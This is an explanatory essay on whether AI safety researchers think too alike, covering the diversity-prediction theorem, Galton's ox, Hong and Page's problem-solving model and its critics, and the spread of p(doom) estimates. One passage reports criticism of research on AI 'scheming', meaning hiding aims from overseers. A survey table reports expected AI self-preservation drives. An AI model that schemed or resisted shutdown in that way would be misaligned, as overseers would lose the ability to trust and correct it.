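# Cognitive diversity, group accuracy and the reliability of AI risk judgments

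## The charge that AI safety researchers think alike, and the terms needed to test it

Cognitive diversity means differences in how people represent a problem, what methods they use and what they conclude. Economists, psychologists and philosophers study it because a group can sometimes judge better than its individual experts. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that, under certain conditions, a majority vote is more reliable than one expert's verdict. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that a crowd's pooled guess at the weight of an ox was closer than individual experts' guesses. Neither effect occurs if everyone makes the same mistake.

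Critics have used this research to argue that people in the artificial intelligence (AI) safety community think too much alike for their agreement to count for much. The community consists of the researchers, funders, forecasters and writers who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Its members publish AI risk judgments, meaning probabilities, dates or rankings concerning harm from AI, and broadcasters and newspapers repeat them.

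### Who belongs to the community

Many AI safety researchers joined the field after reading the same few works. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's most prominent researchers say his essays on existential risk and his Harry Potter fan fiction led them to join. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* drew in others. Much of the field's discussion takes place on LessWrong, the forum of the rationalist movement, an online community devoted to reasoning better. LessWrong's offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, is more selective. New members must first win the trust of existing ones, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong, even if they already work in the field.

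AI safety funding also comes from a small number of donors. Most of the large ones have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money or careers. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, so it funds some of the criticism as well. Funders and researchers live in a few cities, mainly around San Francisco and in London, and often share offices, houses and friends.

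### The charge

Newcomers to AI safety have to accept certain premises before insiders will argue with them at any length. This is understandable, since nobody wants to keep explaining why people may not be able to just unplug the machine. But as a result, most people in the field learned the subject through the same arguments, and if one of those arguments contains a mistake, they all inherit it. In physics an experiment would eventually expose the mistake, but nobody can run an experiment on a catastrophe that has never happened, so researchers can go on believing a persuasive essay that is wrong. An outsider who hears a hundred such people agree that the danger is large therefore learns little more than from hearing one of them.

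Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, found a mistake of roughly this kind. The classic case for a sudden catastrophe involves two jumps, from present systems to human-level AI and from there to something far beyond it. Garfinkel pointed out that its proponents had argued for the second jump but taken the first for granted, and so had overrated the danger of an abrupt leap. An insider found this mistake, which counts somewhat in the community's favour, but nobody knows how many others remain.

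Research on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its aims from the people overseeing it, has drawn the same complaint. Transformer quotes a team of researchers who observe that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the alarming papers and had already argued that human-level AI could arrive soon. The team sees an "ever-present risk of researcher bias and 'groupthink'", and compares the work to the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, which failed in a similar way. The team takes the risk of scheming seriously but criticises the rigour of the research. A later Transformer article, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, extends the charge of insularity from other scholars to the general public, saying the field has shut the public out by design.

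In *EA Safety* (2026), the blogger Venkatesh Rao uses the term "EA formation" for effective altruism, rationalism, AI safety research and parts of the AI industry taken together. Rao, who has had friends in this group for nearly twenty years, argues that its members are well practised at expressing uncertainty within a model, for example by stating 60% confidence instead of 80%. He thinks they are much worse at doubting the model itself, including its assumptions about what counts as value, which futures matter and what kind of evidence to consider.

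Rao bases this on long acquaintance and offers no measurements. Pointing to disagreement inside the field would not be enough to rebut his version of the charge, because ten people can put different numbers into the same faulty model, get different answers, and all be wrong for the same reason.

### The reply from shared evidence

Agreement can also come from looking at the same evidence, as it does among biologists who reject Lamarck's theory of inheritance. AI safety researchers could say that they agree for the same reason, and that outsiders disagree because they don't know the arguments. A survey of 111 AI experts gives this some support. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that the respondents least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the arguments for expecting one. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental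 convergence", the thesis that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation.

The correlation could equally arise because people who already worry about AI seek out the literature and join the field. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which explanation is right. Even if the innocent explanation is correct, it answers only part of the charge. Suppose five doctors all see a fracture on the same X-ray because the film shows one. They are probably right, but if a technician mixed up the films, all five are wrong, and consulting five doctors instead of one gave the patient no extra protection against that error.

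The journalist Dylan Matthews, who now works for Coefficient Giving, offers a different defence, based on the researchers' track record. In 2015 he attended an effective altruism conference, found it full of talk about AI, and wrote an article worrying that the movement had taken a wrong turn. He reasoned partly that if the issue were so important, more than one small community would have noticed, a rule of thumb that many people would endorse. In *the ai people have been right a lot* (2026), he calls that article plainly wrong. The small community had seen that AI might matter enormously, while computer scientists at large, insurers and banks had not.

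That is a good reason not to dismiss a group for being small and close-knit. But it vindicates only a judgment about how important AI would become, which is different from a forecast that AI will kill people. Matthews writes that the people he met in 2015 held different views of the dangers and still do. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts, also reports disagreement. Many of the experts named takeover by a misaligned AI system as the main threat, but the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected.

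### How far the judgments differ

Field also asked respondents to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages for four of them, by occupation:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce human-level AI or better | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
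| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

On whether the risks are overstated, the gap is about two points on a scale where the largest possible gap is four. The last row is more surprising, because the three groups nearly agree that a capable machine will want to survive, as an animal does, an idea critics often single out as the field's unexamined dogma. The groups disagree about whether present methods will produce such a machine and whether anyone could switch it off.

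These averages warrant some caution because only about one in ten of the people contacted replied, and the sample contained about ten safety researchers, most recruited through a single fellowship in Cambridge. Such a sample is poor evidence of how varied the whole community is.

Stated probabilities vary far more. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or higher. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects older figures for "p(doom)", the insiders' term for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe: about 50% from Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, almost 100%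 from Yudkowsky, and 0% from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning and the best-known sceptic. Prominent members of the community therefore differ by a factor of nearly ten, although some of that comes from different time spans and definitions of doom. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support any such number and that the percentage sign makes it seem more authoritative than it is.

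Worry about AI is no longer specific to the AI safety community. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. Neither is independent confirmation of the community's judgments, because the public and the employees have heard its arguments too. Asking for ways to control the pace of development is also different from estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

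### Estimating, searching and choosing

Whether thinking alike harms a group depends on its task. In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, the philosopher Hein Duijf distinguishes three kinds of task, each with its own body of theory.

In a prediction problem, the group estimates a quantity, such as the weight of Galton's ox, the year AI systems will first be able to run a company unaided, or the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100. Each member can write down a number, and someone can average the numbers.

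In a search problem, such as choosing a research agenda for AI safety, a group looks for the best option among thousands. The group can't average a proposal for reading a model's internal workings with one for changing liability law, and a bad suggestion does little harm if the group drops it once a better one turns up. The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page built their model of diverse problem solvers for search problems.

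The remaining kind is classification, where the group picks from a few possible answers, such as yes or no to "Is this system safe to release?" Condorcet's theorem about majorities applies to such questions. If most members choose the same wrong answer, the group's answer is wrong.

A result about one of these tasks does not necessarily hold for the others. Duijf cites a proof by John Weymark that Hong and Page's model does not apply to problems with two options. He also cites simulations by Marc Keuschnigg and Christian Ganser in which diversity mattered mainly for averaged predictions, and much less when a group voted among a few alternatives. A critic who uses Hong and Page to argue that the community's extinction probabilities must be wrong is therefore applying a theorem about searching to a problem of estimation. Whether members talk before pooling their answers also matters, because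 talking lets them exchange evidence and influence one another.

### Bias, noise, independence and calibration

Suppose that in 2015 two panels of five people guessed when an AI system would first pass a certain exam, and the correct answer turned out to be 2026. The first panel guessed 2029, 2030, 2030, 2030 and 2031. Its average is four years late, and that average error is its bias. The second panel guessed 2018, 2022, 2026, 2030 and 2034. Its average is exactly right, but its guesses vary widely, and that scatter is noise. Averaging cancelled out the second panel's errors because some guesses were early and others late, but it couldn't correct the first panel's, which were all late. Anyone who saw only the guesses in 2015 would probably have trusted the first panel more, because its members agreed.

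Two judges are independent when knowing that one has erred doesn't help predict whether the other has. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority is right about 78% of the time. If all three take their answer from the same newspaper, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. Duijf models this dependence by giving each judge a set of sources. The sources err independently of each other, but two judges who consult the same source are not independent, however honestly they reason.

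Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. Nobody can check calibration on human extinction, because it can happen only once and no one would be left to compare the forecasts with the result. Researchers can check calibration on nearer-term questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, but they then have to decide how much a good record on those questions should count as evidence of good judgment on distant ones.

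Diversity also comes in different kinds, and a group can have plenty of one and none of another. Demographic diversity is difference in sex, age, ethnicity, nationality or class. Informational diversity is difference in the facts, sources and experience people draw on, such as the difference between a chip engineer and someone who has investigated industrial accidents. Methodological diversity is difference in technique. One forecaster might count how often past technologies caused disasters, another might build a formal model, and a third might reason from concepts about what a goal-directed machine would do. Ten graduates of the same AI safety fellowship could come from ten countries and still share all their sources and methods.

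### Three questions inside one charge

The complaint that AI safety researchers think alike runs together claims that need separate evidence. Take any member's estimate of some quantity and write it as

x = T + b + e

where T is the truth, b is the error that all members share, and e is the member's own error, which differs from person to person.

*Is the group homogeneous in a way that matters?* Living in Berkeley matters only if it goes along with a shared mistake, that is, if b makes up a large part of the total error. The best measurement of the field's insularity covers only co-authorship. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped who wrote with whom across 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or AI ethics, the neighbouring field concerned with present harms such as biased systems. Of the collaborations that involved a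 safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety specialist, compared with 68.2% for ethics researchers, so the safety side is only a little more inward-looking. These figures don't show whether researchers share a mistake, because co-authors can disagree about nearly everything and people who have never met can have read the same book.

A homogeneous group's shared b may still be small. People who have spent ten years on a subject may share a modest error, while a varied crowd that knows nothing about it makes larger ones. Testing whether homogeneity raises the group's error requires comparing the group with an actual alternative group on the same task, and critics seldom name one.

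*Does it push the error one way?* The case for lowering the community's risk estimates requires b to be above zero, and a common reading list does not show whether b is positive or negative. Computer scientists outside the community also had a common training, and Matthews notes that most of them did not foresee the success of deep learning.

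## Why averaging different estimates reduces error

### Galton's ox

*Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) analyses a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess how much an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The best guesses won prizes. Galton discarded 13 defective or illegible cards and ranked the other 787. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, less than 1% above the weight he reported, 1,198 pounds.

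Both of those numbers are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found a middle guess of 1,208 pounds and a true weight of 1,197. The mean of all the guesses, which Galton published only in a later letter, was also 1,197. The mean was exactly right because the errors cancelled, even though hundreds of people missed by a wide margin and the guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds.

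One competitor also wrote down 1,197, so the crowd did not beat everybody. The crowd included butchers and farmers, and Galton thought the fee had kept practical jokers away, so it was not a random crowd. The errors cancelled because the guesses that were too low happened to balance those that were too high, which is not true of every crowd.

### The theorem and its proof

In *Diversity Bonus*, a recorded University of Michigan lecture, the economist Scott Page presents the diversity-prediction theorem, which he calls "a formal mathematical identity". It relates three quantities. Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average estimate and the truth. Average individual error is the average squared distance between each member's estimate and the truth. Spread is the average squared distance between each member's estimate and the group's average.

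Let x₁, x₂, … xₙ be the estimates, m their average and T the truth. Each member's error splits into two parts:

xᵢ − T = (xᵢ − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − T)² = (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − T) + (m − T)²

Now average over all the members. The middle term vanishes, because the distances of the estimates above and below their own average add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

(m − T)² = average of (xᵢ − T)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

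or, in words:

**collective error = average individual error − spread**

Spread can't be negative, so the collective error is never larger than the average individual error. So someone who has no idea which member to trust will do at least as well, on average, by using the mean as by picking a member at random.

Machine-learning researchers know the same identity from a 1994 proof by Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby, who applied it to groups of models that make a joint prediction. Wood, Mu and colleagues complain in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all such groups work. The identity holds only for squared errors and the ordinary mean. It doesn't cover the median, which Galton preferred, though the median is not a worse choice in practice. In *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*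 (2022), the median of economists' forecasts missed by 19% on average and the mean by 20%.

### Three panels guess a date

Suppose that three fictional panels had guessed the year in which an AI system would first reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The right answer is 2025. (How real forecasters did on this question is a separate matter.)

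| Panel | Guesses | Average guess | Average individual error | Spread | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027, 2028, 2029 | 2028 | 9.67 | 0.67 | 9 |
| B | 2023, 2025, 2030 | 2026 | 9.67 | 8.67 | 1 |
| C | 2023, 2030, 2037 | 2030 | 57.67 | 32.67 | 25 |

The errors are in squared years, so a collective error of 9 means that the panel's average was three years out.

The members of panels A and B are equally accurate as individuals, yet B's average misses by one year and A's by three. Everyone on panel A guessed too late, so averaging cancelled little of their error. The sound core of the case for diversity is that when two groups have the same average individual error, the one with more spread in its estimates must have the more accurate average, by exactly the difference in spread.

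Panel C is the most diverse of the three and the least accurate. Its members made wilder guesses than B's, which raised the spread by 24 points but the average individual error by 48.

A's small gain from averaging, a squared error of 9 instead of 9.67, comes only from squaring the errors. Measured in years, A's members miss by two, three and four, an average of three, and their mean also misses by three, so averaging doesn't help. B's gain remains, because its members miss by 2.33 years on average and their mean misses by only one. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Error of Crowds*, shows that averaging can even hurt. If the penalty for a miss were the square root of the distance, and everyone had erred in the same direction, the group's average would do worse than a randomly chosen member would on average. He was arguing against people who took the theorem as a reason to give up their own estimate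 for the group's. He points out that the identity would hold even if someone treated the brightness of fireflies as a set of estimates. It is a fact about squares, so it isn't enough by itself to decide whom to believe.

### Why more spread need not help

Increasing the spread of the estimates does not necessarily reduce the collective error, even though the formula subtracts the spread. Romaniega (2023) explains why in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, most of which criticizes a different theorem, about searching for solutions. Spread and average individual error are both computed from the same estimates, so changing an estimate to increase the spread also changes the individual errors, except by luck.

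For example, suppose Panel A's current average is 2028 and it recruits a fourth member whose guess is eight years away from that, either 2020 or 2036.

| Panel A with a newcomer | Average guess | Average individual error | Spread | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | 2028 | 9.67 | 0.67 | 9 |
| Newcomer says 2020 | 2026 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 1 |
| Newcomer says 2036 | 2030 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 |

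Both newcomers raise the spread by the same amount, but the one who guesses 2020 cuts the collective error from 9 to 1, while the other nearly triples it. The newcomer who guesses 2020 is less accurate than anyone already on the panel, so people who hire only on individual merit would miss this benefit. Any fourth guess from 2005 to 2027 would have helped, and any guess after 2028 would have hurt. But the panel could have known which kind of newcomer it was getting only if it already knew that its guesses were too late.

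Romaniega describes the theorem as a version of Pythagoras's. The long side of a right-angled triangle stands for individual error, and the two shorter sides stand for spread and collective error. Greater spread must therefore reduce collective error if individual error stays fixed, but not necessarily if individual error grows too. In his numerical example, two people estimate a quantity whose true value is 0.5. When their spread rises from 0.04 to 0.14, their collective error also rises, from 0.0025 to 0.1056, which is more than fortyfold.

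He also shows that accuracy and diversity play unequal roles. Collective error can range from zero to the average individual error. It must therefore fall if the members become accurate enough, but greater diversity eventually raises the upper limit, because average individual error can't be smaller than the spread of their estimates. Wood and colleagues reach much the same view for machine learning, treating diversity as one side of a trade-off and advising against maximising it.

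### Do diverse groups make smaller errors in practice?

Groups with more spread in their estimates could still usually do better in practice, but two studies from the University of São Paulo looked for this pattern and did not find it.

Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, had students estimate the length of a paper strip, the number of candies in a jar and the number of pages in a book. The average estimate was 1.8% too low for the strip, 16.5% too low for the candies and 28.4% too low for the book. The researchers drew thousands of random subgroups from the candy and strip estimates and compared the spread of each subgroup with its error. The correlation was close to zero for the candies. For the strip, it varied from 0.28 in groups of ten to −0.11 in groups of sixty. The subgroups overlap heavily, so they are weaker evidence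 than the same number of independent groups would be.

The candy jar guesses also show that averaging doesn't remove an error people share. A group of five students had the best chance, 14%, of coming within 5% of the true count. Groups of twenty or more had a worse chance than a single student. As groups grew, their averages clustered more tightly around the crowd's typical guess, which was wrong. Small groups' averages varied more, so they were more likely than those of large groups to land near the true count by chance.

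Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, analyzed the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional economic forecasters. For forecasts of American economic output, greater spread was associated with larger collective error, with correlations of 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for a year ahead. A likely reason is that harder questions increase both the disagreement among forecasters and their collective error.

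This finding shows that a wide spread of forecasts is no reason to expect the average to be unusually good. If anything, a wide spread means the question is probably difficult. The finding does not show that diversity harms a panel, because Reia and Fontanari also simulated unbiased forecasters, for whom averaging works very well, and the correlation was still positive, at about 0.4.

Across 8,650 forecasts of ten economic indicators, the group's average beat most of its members 67% of the time and all of them 1.7% of the time. The simulated unbiased groups almost always beat most of their members. In one of the real forecasts, 85% of the 39 economists did better than the group's average. The theorem permits this because four very bad guesses had inflated the average individual error. Reia and Fontanari conclude that the wisdom of crowds is overrated. That seems a little harsh, since beating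 most professionals about two-thirds of the time is useful to anyone who can't tell in advance which professional to follow. But their figures are far from Galton's perfect score, and they are consistent with a group of experts who share some of their errors.

### How Page reads his own theorem

Page has described this relationship in different ways. In a lecture that Romaniega quotes, he explains the madness of crowds by saying that a large collective error requires both a large average individual error and little diversity, so it comes from like-minded people who are all wrong. Romaniega calls this a basic arithmetic mistake. A large collective error does require a large average individual error, but diversity can also be large if the individual error is much larger still, as in Panel C. Page's statement is true if "little" means little compared with the individual error, but a listener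 would be unlikely to understand it that way.

Page is more careful elsewhere, as Romaniega acknowledges. In his book *The Diversity Bonus*, Page rejects picking the three most diverse students for a prediction task, because a very diverse group must also have a high average error. In the University of Michigan's *Office Hours*, he writes that diversity without relevant talent "can be a train wreck".

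Page and Romaniega agree on the algebra and agree that ability matters, but they disagree about how much weight diversity deserves. Page says that a group's error depends equally on accuracy and diversity, since each is one term of the equation. Romaniega replies, correctly, that enough accuracy guarantees a good group estimate and no amount of diversity does. Page's reading works for comparisons like A against B, where individual accuracy is equal, but a person choosing a panel seldom knows that it is. Page's book advises looking for the group whose diversity comes closest to its average error. By the identity, this is the group with the smallest collective error, and finding it requires either the right answer or a record of past questions on which people erred in the same way as they will on the new one.

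### The probability of a single event

For a question such as "Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?", the truth T is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. If three forecasters answer 5%, 10% and 60%, their average is 25%.

| Outcome | Average individual error | Spread | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (T = 1) | 0.6242 | 0.0617 | 0.5625 |
| No catastrophe (T = 0) | 0.1242 | 0.0617 | 0.0625 |

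Anyone can compute the spread today, so we already know that the mean forecast of 25% will score 0.0617 better than the average of the three forecasters' scores, whatever happens. This guarantee is a good reason for an outsider who can't choose between the three to use their mean.

But nobody can compute the other two columns without knowing whether the catastrophe happens. A panel whose members all say 10% would have a smaller error than this one if there is no catastrophe (0.01 against 0.0625), but a larger error if there is one (0.81 against 0.5625). The spread of the estimates therefore doesn't show which panel is more accurate.

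The p(doom) estimates of Christiano, Yudkowsky and LeCun (about 50%, almost 100% and 0%) are another example. If Yudkowsky's estimate is rounded up to 100%, their average is 50%, and their collective error will be 0.25 whether or not doom occurs. Few panels could be more diverse, but their average is what a person who knew nothing might have answered.

Even after seeing whether a catastrophe happened, we could conclude little about how accurate a panel's estimate was. If the true chance were 10%, a panel that estimated exactly 10% would have a squared error of 0.01 if no catastrophe happened, which is nine times in ten, and 0.81 if one did.

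In the comments below his post, Yudkowsky objects that the natural way to score a probability is by its logarithm, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and that the identity does not apply to that score. Wood and colleagues have since proved a version that does. It uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them, and then rescales the result. For the three forecasters above, this gives 17% instead of 25%. It also gives 0% whenever one member says 0%, unless another says 100%. Anyone who wants to pool AI risk judgments therefore has to choose a scoring rule first, and that choice can change the answer considerably.

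### Herding

The identity also appears in a LessWrong argument against herding among forecasters, including those who predict the course of AI. If everyone makes the same prediction, the spread is zero and the collective error equals the average individual error, so asking many people is no better than asking one. On this argument, forecasters who all use the same approved method should worry about how closely they agree.

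The algebra is correct, but it does not follow that the forecasters lost any accuracy by converging. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) gives the formula for what happens when people revise their estimates, which comes from subtracting the identity before the revision from the identity after it:

change in average individual error = change in collective error + change in spread

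Suppose the members of panel B, who guessed 2023, 2025 and 2030, talk until they agree. If they all settle on their average, 2026, the spread falls to zero and the average individual error drops from 9.67 to 1, while the collective error stays at 1. If they all defer to the member who said 2025, the collective error falls to zero. If they all defer to the one who said 2030, it rises to 25. The spread disappears in all three cases, so its loss can't explain the higher error in the last one.

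After the discussion, one member's answer is as good as the panel's, but it may draw on what each of the three members knew. That member's answer before the discussion would not have done so, which is why it is misleading to say that you might as well have asked one person.

The argument is stronger when it concerns experts whose shared training gives them correlated errors, but the identity has no term for correlation. Page's lecture slides include a separate formula with such a term, which would be a better starting point for critics of herding.

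## The claim that diversity trumps ability

The diversity-prediction theorem is about averaging numbers. People who work on a problem together can also take turns improving one another's ideas, and then one good suggestion may be enough. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that "diversity trumps ability", meaning that a randomly chosen team can outperform a team of the best individual solvers. In the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, Page gave the intuition that the best solvers tend to think about a problem in similar ways, so they may not be very effective as a group.

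*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) lists uses of the claim in biomedical engineering, in work on tuberculosis programmes and in a US Supreme Court brief about the armed forces. If the claim held generally, any field that hires its strongest applicants, including AI safety, would be making a mistake. Hong and Page supported it with a theorem and a computer simulation, not with experiments on people.

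### A problem with four possible solutions

In the model, a problem is a list of possible solutions. Each has a value, and one has the highest value. A solver is a rule, or function φ, that starts from any solution x and returns one that is at least as good:

V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x)

No solver makes a solution worse. Applying the same solver twice in a row achieves no more than applying it once, because the first application already improves the solution as far as that solver can. A solver's ability is the average value it reaches over all starting points. The members of a team take turns, each improving the solution as far as possible before handing it on, and the team stops when no member can change it.

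The theorem needs three more assumptions. The first is that the problem is difficult, meaning no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point. The second is that the solvers are diverse, meaning that for every solution short of the best, at least one solver would change it. The third is that one solver has a higher average than any other.

Romaniega gives a small example that satisfies all of this. The middle columns show where each solver goes from each starting point.

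| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | | 12/16 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

Solver 1 is the best individual, but if it starts at a, it moves to b and gets stuck there. Solver 2 is worse on average but can get from b to c, and solver 1 can then get from c to d. Together they find the best solution from every starting point, whereas two copies of solver 1 would still get stuck at b.

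Solver 3 has the same average score as solver 2 but can't help solver 1, because its only move is one that solver 1 already makes. Solver 1 needs a partner that can move from b. Nobody could identify that partner from the average scores or from the fact that it differs from solver 1, because solver 3 also differs from solver 1.

Romaniega mistakenly adds that a group without solver 1 cannot outperform solver 1 in this example. Solvers 2 and 3 can go from a to b to c together, so they average 13/16, while solver 1 averages 12/16. They reach d only if they start there, but the two weaker solvers still beat the strongest one by the theorem's measure, so the example supports Hong and Page more than Romaniega acknowledges.

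### What the theorem compares

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson explains the proof with a die. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face, and solver 1 is the best. The die is thrown fifty times, and each throw adds a copy of the matching solver to a team. The chance that the team includes all six solvers is above 99.9%. A team with all six always reaches the best solution, because at least one of them can improve on any lesser solution.

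If we now throw the die 10,000 times and choose the best fifty solvers from the results, we get fifty copies of solver 1, because it will have come up far more than fifty times. Fifty copies do no better than one, which sometimes gets stuck, so the random fifty beat the best fifty.

The theorem generalises this. With probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers outperform the best N₁ of N drawn solvers. In the example, N₁ is 50 and N is 10,000. The theorem doesn't specify the size of these numbers, and they can be much larger than the number of different solvers in existence.

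### The simulation

The simulation is better evidence because its team of top performers has different solvers rather than copies. Grim and colleagues repeated it with a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value from 1 to 100. A solver is an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, which makes 1,320 possible solvers. For example, the solver (12, 4, 5) checks the point twelve steps ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then tries four points ahead, then five, then twelve again, until none of the three leads to a higher value. A team's members take turns in the same way, and the team's score is the average value it reaches over all 2,000 starting points.

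*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) reports that Hong and Page's random teams of ten scored 94.53, while their teams of the ten best solvers scored 92.56. Grim and colleagues used teams of nine and got 94.82 for the random teams and 92.53 for the best solvers. The gap is only about two points, but the random team was ahead on 97.6% of 1,000 different rings.

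The top solvers lose because they are too alike. On one ring, the nine best used only five step lengths (2, 4, 5, 6 and 12), and all nine used both 4 and 12. Nine random solvers use, on average, about eleven of the twelve possible lengths. When one member of the random team gets stuck, another can usually try a step that nobody has tried yet.

As Thompson points out, though, the simulation does not illustrate the theorem. The theorem assumes that some solver can always improve on any solution short of the best. On the ring, every solver gets stuck at the second-highest point unless the highest lies within one step of it. Grim and colleagues accept this and treat the simulation as the real support for the claim.

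### Thompson's objections and the replies

Thompson found that the theorem was false as printed. Suppose four solutions a, b, c and d have values 1, 2, 2 and 3. Solver 1 moves from a to d but stays put at b and c. Solver 2 moves from a or b to c, and solver 3 moves from a or c to b. The printed assumptions all hold, since some solver would change every solution below d. But a team that starts at b can only move back and forth between b and c, which are equally good, so it never reaches d. The theorem needs the further condition that no two solutions have the same value (mathematically, that V is one-to-one), which makes every change an improvement.

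Page answered in a 2015 letter that the counterexample breaks a condition in his book, which requires that some solvers can find a better solution from any point short of the best. Daniel Kuehn argued in 2017 that a tie-breaking rule would fix the problem, since a shopper who is indifferent between one more apple and one more orange still makes it to the cashier. Romaniega, who quotes both replies, rejects them. The condition printed in the book is weaker than the one Page describes in his letter, and the counterexample satisfies it. The tie-breaking rule would settle whether the team stops at b or at c, but no one would reach d.

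Thompson and Romaniega are right about this, but the theorem is easily repaired by assuming that somebody can always *improve* the solution, not just change it. Romaniega agrees that this works, but objects that the new assumption requires a more able solver at each point where others get stuck and has nothing to do with diversity. This seems to me largely a dispute over words.

When most people praise a different perspective, they have in mind a solver who is weaker on average but knows how to get out of b.

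The theorem's use of clones is harder to defend. Ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, as Thompson remarks, but ten human painters would divide the work. Page's book applied the theorem to an employer choosing two hundred people from thousands of applicants. Thompson says the theorem would apply only if the employer had a large supply of clones of every applicant.

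Hong and Page anticipated some of this, writing that the top performers are identical only in a simplified version and merely similar in the general one. Romaniega replies that the general version also draws copies, and that it assumes the similarity among the top performers. Without repeats the theorem can fail, because the best team may then include everyone who made the random team succeed. In the four-solution example, no team could beat solvers 1 and 2 working together.

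Thompson also argues that the corrected theorem is trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that all the solvers together always find the best solution and that the best solver alone does not always find it, so the whole group must do better. In his book, Page compares the certainty of the result to that of 1 + 1 = 2. His critics more or less agree, but they think the result is about as uninformative. Romaniega proves a version without clones or probability in a few lines.

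According to Grim and colleagues, Kuehn argues that such criticisms do little harm to the way political theorists use the result, but Romaniega thinks they do a lot. His main example is Hélène Landemore, who bases an argument for democracy partly on the theorem and has written that a random group of people who think differently can beat "a bunch of Einsteins". The Einsteins lose only because the theorem treats any number of them as no better than one. The same assumptions imply that a large enough random group always agrees unanimously on the right answer, which Landemore does not expect of real deliberation.

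Romaniega then proves a rival theorem, in which ability trumps diversity. One member of his diverse team moves from one particular solution to a worse one, and discussion ends in deadlock if one member reverses another's move. That team sometimes gets stuck, while a less diverse team whose members never move to a worse solution always succeeds. He is right to claim no social relevance for this result, because his deadlock rule favours ability as conveniently as the clones favour diversity. But it shows how much the outcome depends on modelling details that nobody has checked against real teams.

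Thompson objects that the simulation demonstrates the power of randomness rather than diversity. She reran it and got the same result as Hong and Page, but she points out that random choices improve many algorithms, including tests of whether a number is prime. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing two solvers' lists position by position. By that measure, her ten random solvers scored 131 out of a possible 135, and her ten best scored 120. If diversity caused the random team's success, a team with the maximum score should do even better, but the maximally diverse teams she tried all did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

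The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that other measures of diversity give the opposite result. The solvers (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) differ in every position, so they count as maximally diverse on Hong and Page's measure, yet they have only three step lengths between them. A better measure is coverage, the share of all step lengths that somebody on the team can use. In an online supplement to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Singer and his co-authors built teams whose members avoided step lengths that earlier members had. These teams beat random ones at every setting shown.

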